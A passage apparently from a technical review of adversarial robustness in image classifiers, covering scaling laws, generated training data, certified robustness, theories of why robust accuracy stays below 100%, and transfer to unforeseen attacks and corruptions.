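Under this law, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Going from DeepMind's 66% to 90% would take around 13 tenfold increases in computation. The exponent is so small that rounding it greatly changes this estimate, which would be 9 tenfold increases if the true value were 0.015 and 27 if it were 0.005. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to computation.

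The curve is probably flat because none of these networks had more than a million generated images, so larger budgets went into bigger networks, longer training and stronger attacks on the same data. Bartoldson and colleagues also added new images as they increased computation. Debenedetti and colleagues found that generated data, the training loss and the number of parameters were among the most important factors for predicting a network's robustness. Once generated images were included, the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging mattered less, and network size mattered more.

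### Transformers need the generated images

Both laws were based only on Wide ResNets. Transformers had done worse on CIFAR-10, although they already led the RobustBench ranking for ImageNet, which has far more training images. Wu and colleagues suspected that transformers lacked enough data on CIFAR-10, so they trained them on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released.

An experiment with different mixtures of real and generated images supports this. A ViT-B/2, the smaller of the two transformers, had 56.9% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained on CIFAR-10 alone, 62.6% with 10% generated images, and 73.8% with 90%. Training on generated images alone gave 73.6%, so the real photographs added almost nothing beyond what the generator had already learned from them.

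| Network | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

One pass here means 50,000 images. With equally long training, ViT-B/2 was slightly more robust than the WRN-70-16, with a third of the parameters and a little over half the computation per image. The transformers required a different optimiser, but this does not explain the difference, because the same change raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by only 0.1 points.

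The larger ViT-L/2 was trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, but only 50 million of them were different. Repeating each generated image about eight times evidently did not prevent further gains. ViT-L/2 probably did not reach its higher score with less computation, since its training speed suggests that it uses at least as much per image as the WRN-94-16. Nobody has fitted a comparable scaling law to these transformers, so it is unclear whether their robust accuracy levels off at a higher value or only approaches the same limit faster.

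Robust accuracy also seems to grow with model size and data on ImageNet, but the evidence is less systematic. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger ImageNet models generally had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues' gains from four million generated images suggest that ImageNet networks can still benefit from more data. Bartoldson and colleagues left tests of their scaling law on transformers and on ImageNet to future work.

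### Noise and filtering before classification

Stalder and colleagues tried to get more robustness from the same amount of computation by changing the input. Their preprocessor adds random noise to every pixel and then repeatedly applies a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while keeping its edges sharp. They use it both during adversarial training and at inference. Their largest network, a WRN-82-12 trained with 50 million generated images, applies the filter 20 times in training and 100 times at inference.

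Standard AutoAttack is unreliable on randomised defences, so Stalder and colleagues also ran a version that averages gradients over many random draws.

| Network | Without preprocessor | Standard AutoAttack | AutoAttack for random defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 1 million generated images | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 50 million | 71.41% (150 million images) | 74.32% | 73.00% |

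Under the more suitable test, the best network scores below the 2024 record, although it used only about 35% as much training computation. The gains for the small networks are probably somewhat overstated. When Stalder and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' training of a WRN-28-10 with 20 million images, they got almost three points less than the published 67.31% and could not explain the difference. Compared with the published figure, the preprocessor added 3.6 points instead of 6.5. For the WRN-82-12, whose baseline comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, the preprocessor added 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

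The preprocessor improves robust accuracy, but the gain shrinks with scale. In fits by Stalder and colleagues, ten times the computation adds 3.25 points of robust accuracy with the preprocessor and 4.21 points in earlier work without it. The two lines would meet near 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, but the uncertainty in the fits is large. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn similar filtering on their own.

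They also suspect some gradient masking. Against perturbations larger than 8/255, the advantage was unusually large under ordinary attacks but not under an attack they had designed for this preprocessor. At 8/255, the smaller networks gained at least 5.5 points under every attack in that comparison, including that one. Earlier randomised defences failed when outsiders attacked them, so independent tests would be valuable.

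### Guaranteed robustness and the amount of data

A lack of data also limits networks whose robustness can be proved. One way to get such a proof is to build a 1-Lipschitz network, which constrains every layer so that its output never changes by more than its input, measured in the ℓ2 norm. If the correct class then outscores every other class by more than √2 · ε, no change to the image of size ε or less can alter the prediction. The share of test images that meet this condition is the certified accuracy, and no future attack within that size limit can reduce it.

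Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained such networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. They trained longer on the smaller subsets to keep total computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points at an ℓ2 bound of 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains soon levelled off. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the results followed an S-shaped curve, which starts flat near chance, rises by a steady amount per doubling and flattens again near 100%.

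Generated images have not sustained that rate in other experiments. Going from 50,000 images to a million is a little over four doublings, which would add more than 20 points at that rate. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added a million EDM images under the same ℓ2 bound and raised their best network's certified accuracy from 64.39% to 68.93%. Accuracy was 69.05% with 5 million images and 69.03% with 10 million.

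Short training may have limited these gains. The network saw only about 21 million generated images, whatever the size of the set, and longer training had helped it before. Prach and Lampert, who usually trained for 3,000 passes instead of 600, report that their trend did continue when they added generated images. Under the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, Altstidl and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 41.78%. In the same year, Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 70.69% accurate under attack.

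In the worst case, a robust classifier can need far more data than either experiment suggests. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian example, the number of samples required grows with the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert constructed an example in which it grows exponentially. Each data point is a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and an arbitrary rule labels every corner. One additional coordinate, with a tiny value, reveals the label. An ordinary classifier only has to read that coordinate, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each corner separately. Every added dimension doubles the number of corners.

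CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure, though it is less extreme. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 patterns that account for most of the variation between images, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified about 85% of test images correctly, using differences that are mostly too small for a robust network to rely on.

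## Why robust accuracy stays below 100%

The best network still misclassifies about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Researchers have offered several explanations. The attack may change some images so much that their labels no longer fit. High clean accuracy and high robust accuracy may be incompatible. The networks may have too few parameters or be trained on too little data. They may also label countless inputs "frog" when no person would see a frog in them. More than one of these explanations can be true, and more data would help under only some of them.

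### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the plateau near 90% in their scaling law reflected a flaw in the law or in the test. They took the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack and showed the attacked versions to three members of their research team. Each person assigned every image to one of the ten classes with low or high confidence, in batches of 100 over several days. The same three people then classified the unattacked versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can read images, also classified the attacked versions.

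On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, the researchers assumed that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly. This gives 90.46%, close to the plateau that the scaling law predicts for perfect training images.

The study also sorted the 2,629 images into valid and invalid. An image was valid if at least two of the four participants named its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had added what looked like features of a bird, deer or dog. The rest showed no clear object.

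Invalid images explain only part of why the network's robust accuracy is below 100%. They make up 28% of its errors, and removing them from the test raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The estimate for people also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network remains about 17 points behind them.

The 90% figure is also rough. It comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the project and knew CIFAR-10 well, and it assumes that they would have correctly classified 7,371 images they never saw. Their accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unattacked ones, which means that they misclassified more than a tenth of these images even without the attack. Hard photographs therefore probably account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points that people lose. This is unsurprising, since the images they saw included the ones that the network gets wrong without an attack, about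 630 of the 10,000 test images.

The attack also targeted only one network. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figures do not measure how people would perform against attacks aimed directly at humans, which might lower their accuracy further. Attacking a different network would produce different images. Earlier work on ImageNet found that images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks become more robust. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau could be partly a coincidence.

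The attacks used in training may also make some images ambiguous. In one example, a ten-step attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network then had to learn to call a horse. The researchers suggest removing such images from training too, but did not test how much this would help.

### A distribution in which accuracy costs robustness

Adversarially trained networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this may be unavoidable, and constructed a simple distribution in which it is. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

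x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = η·y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1

The first feature is strong but sometimes wrong. The others are nearly useless individually but very accurate together. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03·y to −0.03·y. This reduces the accuracy of a classifier that relies on their average from 99.9% to 0.1%. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the first feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

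To do better than 95% on clean data, a classifier has to trust the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. Suppose the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. Without an attack, this almost always means that the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which happens for 5% of the examples with that label. Under attack, the same pattern appears whenever the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. The two cases look identical, so no classifier can get both right. The attacked case is 19 times as common, and the theorem has the same ratio in it:

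robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · (1 − clean accuracy)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. At 99% clean accuracy, the limit falls to 19%. Unlimited data would not raise these limits, because the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes from the data distribution itself.

It is less clear that this explains the gap on CIFAR-10. In the example, a classifier that gives up a little clean accuracy can still be 95% robust. For the same mechanism to keep robust accuracy on photographs near 75%, the features that survive an attack would have to identify the class only about 75% of the time. People in the human study identified the class considerably more often than that, even allowing for the study's weaknesses.

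### Are the classes far enough apart?

In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the classes overlap because Gaussian noise can take any value. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image datasets do not look like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images, while the attacker can move an image by only 0.031. Results were similar on MNIST, SVHN and a reduced version of ImageNet once the researchers had set aside a handful of mislabeled duplicates and very noisy images.

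If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists for any attack smaller than r. It measures the distance from the input to the set of all possible images of each class and picks the nearest class. On CIFAR-10, images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, and an attack moves an image by at most 0.031. The attacked image is therefore still at least 0.181 from any image of another class, so the classifier picks the correct class. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in the task.

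The separation is a weaker property than it sounds. Two images are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 on a 0-to-255 scale. Even two photographs of the same frog would usually differ by that much in at least one value. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that uncollected images may include closer pairs. Most importantly, the perfect classifier requires every possible image of each class. With a finite training set, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not guaranteed to be perfect. Similarly, a perfectly robust classifier exists in Prach and Lampert's cube example, but learning it takes far too much data.

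An attacked image of a horse may look like a dog to people but still be closer, pixel by pixel, to the original image than to any real photograph of a dog. A machine could in principle recover the label where people cannot, which weakens the claim that such invalid images set a strict limit on robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods instead, because their networks were also far more robust on training images than on test images. To reduce this gap, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10, dropout narrowed the gap from 43 to 26 points and raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. With TRADES at β = 3 on SVHN, it raised robust accuracy by 8 points and clean accuracy by more than 2 points. However, it slightly lowered robust accuracy with standard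 adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

### What extra data did to the trade-off

The DeepMind results show a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and how to change it. The table lists four ways Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 in 2020, ordered by clean accuracy.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 only: clean | CIFAR-10 only: robust | With web images: clean | With web images: robust |
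|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with divergence as the attack loss | 88.21% | 48.53% | 91.86% | 56.89% |
| Standard | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Standard, trained at 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

In both settings, robust accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls with each row down the table. Changing the method mostly raises one and lowers the other when the data is fixed. With every method the group used, adding 500,000 web images raised clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points and robust accuracy by 7 to 8.

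Generated images had much the same effect. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 100 million generated images raised the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by nine points and its clean accuracy by about 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100, a million generated images raised robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

These results are consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' argument, because in their example too, a classifier trained on very little data could improve in both clean and robust accuracy until it reached the limit. The results show that the networks of 2020 and 2021 were well short of any such limit. More recent networks have recovered almost all of the lost clean accuracy. The best transformer has 95.76% clean accuracy, about the same as an ordinary network, and 74.97% robust accuracy. If a trade-off is holding it back, we would expect it to gain a lot of robustness by giving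 up a few points of clean accuracy, but nobody has shown that it can.

### How many parameters smooth fitting takes

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity*, suggested that the trade-off comes from the classifiers, not the task. He constructed tasks in which a simple classifier is very accurate, even with random noise added to its input, but no simple classifier withstands an attack. Robust classification may just require a more complex network.

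Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put a number on this. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A function with a small L cannot react strongly to a small change. Suppose a network with N parameters fits n training examples, each with d values, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Up to constants and logarithms, they proved that

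L ≥ √(nd/N)

About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but L is then around √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as Gaussians and the uniform distribution on a sphere. On such data, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L, and give the examples random labels of +1 and −1. The function has to be near +1 on some examples and near −1 on others. By isoperimetry, at least one of these values has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/L²).
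2. The chance that this function fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with N parameters can represent roughly exp(N) noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(N − nd/L²).
4. Unless N is at least about nd/L², this chance is negligible. Solving for L gives the law.

The number of parameters the law requires for CIFAR-10 depends on which dimension is used for d. With all 3,072 input values, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, which is between the sizes of DeepMind's WRN-28-10 (36 million parameters) and WRN-70-16 (267 million). But photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to hold for some smaller "effective" dimension. With an effective dimension of 20, a million parameters would be enough.

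They made similar estimates themselves and called them highly speculative. For MNIST, they predicted that a robust network would need 1 million to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, they predicted 10 billion to 100 billion. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion, which they suggested might be too few.

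The law doesn't predict how robust a given network will be, for three reasons. It gives only a necessary condition, and an ordinary WRN-70-16 has as many parameters as a robust one but isn't robust. It concerns the ℓ2 norm, although its authors believe a version holds for ℓ∞. It also describes how smoothly a network fits its training examples, whereas adversarially trained networks fail mostly on new images.

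Bubeck and Sellke's law also assumes noisy labels, because without noise a small smooth function might fit all the data. The law does not apply if training stops before the network memorises the noise, and they saw Rice and colleagues' success with early stopping as a confirmation. A network trained on each of 100 million generated images about once has little chance to memorise anything, so the law hardly constrains it.

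Later theory has made the law less useful as a guide to network size. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the data distribution and obtains the weaker bound √(n/N), under which about n parameters may be enough for robust fitting. It also concludes that a large amount of data hurts robust fitting, because the network must fit more noisy labels smoothly. This does not contradict the gains from web images, because those are gains in performance on new images.

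Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* solves part of it. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, an attack of ℓ2 size ρ and label noise of variance σ², the robust squared loss on new data exceeds the robust loss on training data by at least

σ² − (√(training loss) + Lρ)²

where the training loss is the one without an attack. If a function memorises its noisy labels, the training loss is zero and the gap is at least σ² − L²ρ². Fitting the training set smoothly is therefore no guarantee of robustness on new data. The paper goes on to derive lower bounds on L, one of which grows with the number of examples as n^(1/d). For 100 million images and d = 3,072, that factor is about 1.006, too small to say anything about CIFAR-10 networks.

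The experiments give better evidence about capacity than these laws do. DeepMind gained much more from larger networks when it had plenty of data, and after Uesato and colleagues added web images, their smaller network could no longer fit its training images under attack. Too little data and too few parameters are hard to treat as separate explanations, because fixing one can leave the other as the limit on robust accuracy.

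### The inputs that a network accepts as a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, such as frogs, as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. The set includes images that don't look like anything. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise, repeatedly adjust it to raise the probability of the class, and stop once the probability passes 90%.

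They then estimate the dimension of the set, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which its members vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their D principal directions. If all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is spread equally over all D directions, the ratio is D.

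The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary WRN-28-10, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies exponentially more images as frogs than people do. If those images fill almost the whole space, every photograph of a truck is close to an image that the network classifies as a frog, and an attacker only needs to find that image.

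Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks from RobustBench, including a 2021 DeepMind network and Bartoldson and colleagues' record network. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, which also lay further from random starting points. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. Samples from nearly all of the sets looked like noise. But in a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the three classes with ratios of 140 or less were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. The correlation between dimension and robustness also held on ImageNet.

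### Does the high dimension cause the vulnerability?

The correlation is clear, but it doesn't show that the high dimension is the cause. None of the 18 networks had been trained to have a lower dimension, and they differ in many other ways.

The sampling method may also produce much of the correlation by itself. Pure random noise has a participation ratio of about 3,060 when computed from a million samples. If tiny adjustments are enough to make a network 90% confident, the finished samples are still almost pure noise, so their measured dimension must be close to the maximum. If the network needs large adjustments, the samples move further from the noise and share more structure. The measured dimension and robust accuracy therefore both depend on how easily small gradient steps change the network's output, so adversarial training could change both without either causing the other.

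The 90% threshold adds to the problem because it is much stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Robust networks are only about 60 to 70% confident even on test images they classify correctly. An attack succeeds if any wrong class gets the highest confidence, even if that confidence is below 90%.

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a toy model in which the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random among images with D values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

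(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In their simulation with D = 3,072, this fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. So higher dimension does bring the set closer. But an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of only 3. Even in the most favourable case, the toy model leaves the set well out of the attacker's reach, and something else has to explain why real networks fail at this distance.

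A network can also be fairly robust despite having a high dimension. One of the 18 networks had 43% robust accuracy, with participation ratios ranging from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A low dimension may still be necessary for robust accuracy near 100%, as the authors propose. To test that, researchers would have to lower the dimension without adversarial training and check whether robustness improves.

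### Which explanations leave room for more data

If people have judged the invalid images correctly, no amount of data will help with about 7% of the test set, but networks could still reach about 93% robust accuracy. Unlimited data would not remove an inherent trade-off between clean and robust accuracy either. If there is such a trade-off, clean accuracy would start to fall as more data raised robust accuracy, but so far the two have mostly risen together. If the limit comes from a shortage of data, more images would remove it, as long as the networks also grow and the generated images are close enough to real ones.

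Salvatore and colleagues see training on diffusion images as a way to bring the set of inputs a network accepts closer to the set of real photographs. This explanation may or may not be right, because adversarial training corrects a network only very close to its training images, and nearly all possible images are noise that no training set will ever cover.

Researchers could settle much of this by measuring one network's robust accuracy on three sets of images: the generated images it was trained on, new images from the same generator, and real test images. A drop from the first set to the second would be due to too little data, and a drop from the second to the third would be due to flaws in the generator. Errors on the training images would have to come from too small a network, imperfect training, a trade-off or invalid images. Training a larger network and showing the remaining errors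 to people would help separate these causes.

DeepMind trained one network only on images generated by a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was about 64% on new generated images and 58% on real ones, so flaws in the generator explain about 6 of the 42 points separating it from 100%. DeepMind did not measure the network's robust accuracy on its training images, which would show how much of the other 36 points more data could recover.

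The networks that DeepMind trained and tested on BigGAN images made almost no errors under attack. Near-perfect robustness is therefore possible on small colour images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, at least when the classes are as easy to tell apart as BigGAN's. These networks could also provide a simple test of the dimension hypothesis. If one of them had perceptual manifolds with thousands of dimensions, low dimension could not be a precondition for robustness.

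## Whether the gains carry over to other attacks and other systems

The robust accuracies so far measure how well networks classify images altered in the way they trained to resist, usually by at most 8/255 per pixel value. Attackers outside the laboratory can ignore that limit and change a few pixels a lot, add fog to a picture or alter a face's make-up. The limit also has no direct equivalent for a chatbot or a Go program.

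### Other norms and larger changes

Training against attacks bounded in one norm also gives a network some robustness to attacks bounded in another, because the two sets of allowed changes overlap. Under an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 (almost the same as the 128/255 in DeepMind's other papers), an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3/255 each. Training at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 exposes the network to larger changes than these. But the ℓ2 attacker can also change a single value by about 128/255, which the ℓ∞ limit rules out during training.

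Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, measured how much robustness carries over. All the networks in this DeepMind paper are ResNet-50s. The weight perturbation method flattens the loss around a network's weights.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | ℓ2 attack, 1.0 | ℓ∞ attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.47% |
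| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.08% | 51.66% | 16.64% | 78.20% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, with weight perturbation | 84.36% | 57.01% | 24.07% | 77.98% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 91.02% | 67.06% | 30.73% | 79.77% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, with weight perturbation | 89.20% | 71.79% | 44.83% | 80.21% |

ℓ∞ training raised accuracy under the smaller ℓ2 attack from zero to 51.7%, about 15 points below the accuracy from ℓ2 training. Weight perturbation added 5.4 points, so a better training method can also help against a norm the network was not trained for. Doubling the ℓ2 limit removed much of the robustness in every case.

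The ℓ2-trained network was slightly ahead even under the ℓ∞ attack of 2/255. Changing every value by 2/255 is an ℓ2 change of 0.43, which is within the limit used in its training. Changing every value by 8/255 is an ℓ2 change of 1.74, more than three times that limit.

DeepMind's 2020 training recipe carries over better than the networks trained with it. The group also used the recipe to train new networks for the ℓ2 norm, and those set records too.

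The size of the allowed change, ε, matters as well as the norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a network on each image, and plotted the share of images that need a change larger than ε, for every ε. The curves for different networks often cross, so their ranking depends on ε. When ε moved away from RobustBench's usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. A small lead at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that a network would also do better against a slightly stronger attacker.

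### Attacks the defender did not foresee

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes against attacks that differ more from their training. Six of the attacks were unforeseen: an ℓ1 attack, elastic warping, changes to an image's compressed JPEG version, and artificial fog, snow and patterned noise. In each, the attacker optimises the distortion, for example by choosing where the fog is thickest.

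Because the attacks differ in difficulty, Kang and colleagues scored each network relative to networks trained against the attack in question:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack)

The table gives the score against ℓ∞ attacks and the average score against the six unforeseen ones. Training limits are on the 0-to-255 scale.

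| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training with a moderate ℓ∞ limit tripled the score against unforeseen attacks. Raising that limit from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by almost 5, so a higher ℓ∞ score doesn't guarantee better resistance to other attacks. Training against ℓ2 attacks carried over best to unforeseen ones. Its limit of 2,400 allows a change of only about 6 per value when spread evenly over one of these images.

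In these comparisons, Kang and colleagues varied the strength of the training attack. DeepMind mostly kept the strength fixed and added data, which might improve robustness to both kinds of attack at once.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Its attacks include random noise, masks, common corruptions and changes of artistic style, none of which use the model's gradients. Ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than some trained on much larger, less selective collections. Image selection also mattered in DeepMind's web-image experiments.

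Progress against many attacks at once has been limited. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including warping and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. The worst case is a severe standard, because just one of the 180 combinations of attack type and strength determines the result, but it is the relevant standard if the attacker can choose freely among them.

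### Adversarial changes to the style of a face

DeepMind also tried training directly against realistic changes to images. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) used StyleGAN, which generates images from separate codes for coarse features, such as pose, and fine features, mainly colour. The paper's method, AdvMix, assumes that the fine codes do not affect the label.

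1. Find the codes with which StyleGAN reproduces a training photograph.
2. Keep the coarse codes and replace the fine ones with random ones.
3. Adjust the fine codes by gradient ascent to increase the classifier's loss.
4. Train the classifier on the resulting image with the original label.

AdvMix uses the same min-max training as before, but the attacker searches over styles instead of pixel changes. The group tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with classifiers for smiling and three other attributes that the paper does not name. In the table, "attacked" means that the classifier was tested against a similar search for styles that make it fail.

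| Training | Smiling: clean | Smiling: attacked | Hardest attribute: clean | Hardest attribute: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.22% | 18.60% | 78.05% | 0.23% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 91.11% | 60.93% | 76.61% | 9.74% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 89.29% | 56.19% | 74.39% | 5.68% |
| Random style changes | 90.36% | 23.51% | 76.41% | 0.42% |
| AdvMix | 92.29% | 74.55% | 79.47% | 47.95% |

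AdvMix reduced the smile detector's error rate on clean images by 21%, and it was more accurate on clean images than ordinary training for all four attributes. Training for robustness to style changes therefore did not lower accuracy here, whereas training for ℓ∞ robustness usually does. Standard ℓ∞ adversarial training also improved robustness to style changes on every attribute, although it included no such changes. The test under attack gave AdvMix an advantage because it used the same kind of search as AdvMix's training.

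Random style changes helped much less, because random sampling seldom finds the variations that cause errors. Gowal and colleagues showed this more clearly with coloured digits and a generator that made 99.9% of them red. A simple classifier trained on random colour changes reached 53.56% accuracy on digits with an even mix of colours, while AdvMix reached 85.00%. With an unbiased generator, random changes did slightly better than AdvMix, at 88.55% compared with 85.07%.

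The method requires knowing which codes don't affect the label. That is plausible for smiling and colour, but for many tasks nobody can cleanly separate those codes from the ones that do.

### Fog, noise and blur

Corruptions such as noise and fog involve no attacker, but adversarial training changes how well a network copes with them. CIFAR-10-C, a standard test, applies 15 types of corruption to the test images at five strengths each. Calian and colleagues reported these error rates, where lower is better:

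| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | Adversarial, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49.8% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| Glass blur | 53.2% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Fog | 17.0% | 40.1% | 33.9% |
| Contrast | 28.6% | 56.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of all 15 | 29.4% | 23.6% | 17.4% |

Adversarial training helped most against noise and blur but roughly doubled the errors under fog and changes in contrast. This is probably because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixel values, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences.

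DeepMind's 2020 network for the ℓ2 norm, trained with web images, had an average error of 12.32%, about 5 points below the ℓ2 network in the table. So more data and a better recipe seem to help against corruptions too, although the architectures also differed.

Calian and colleagues then developed AdversarialAugment, or AdA, to train against corruptions. It passes each photograph through a network that outputs an image, such as one that sharpens low-resolution pictures. Tiny changes to that network's weights produce colour shifts, blur and other distortions, and AdA searches for the changes that most increase the classifier's loss:

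min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ν of L( f_θ( c_{φ+δ}(x) ), y ) ]

c is the image-producing network, φ is its weights and δ is the change to them. ν limits the change in each layer's weights to 1.5% of their size. A further check reduces distortions that make the image too different from the original.

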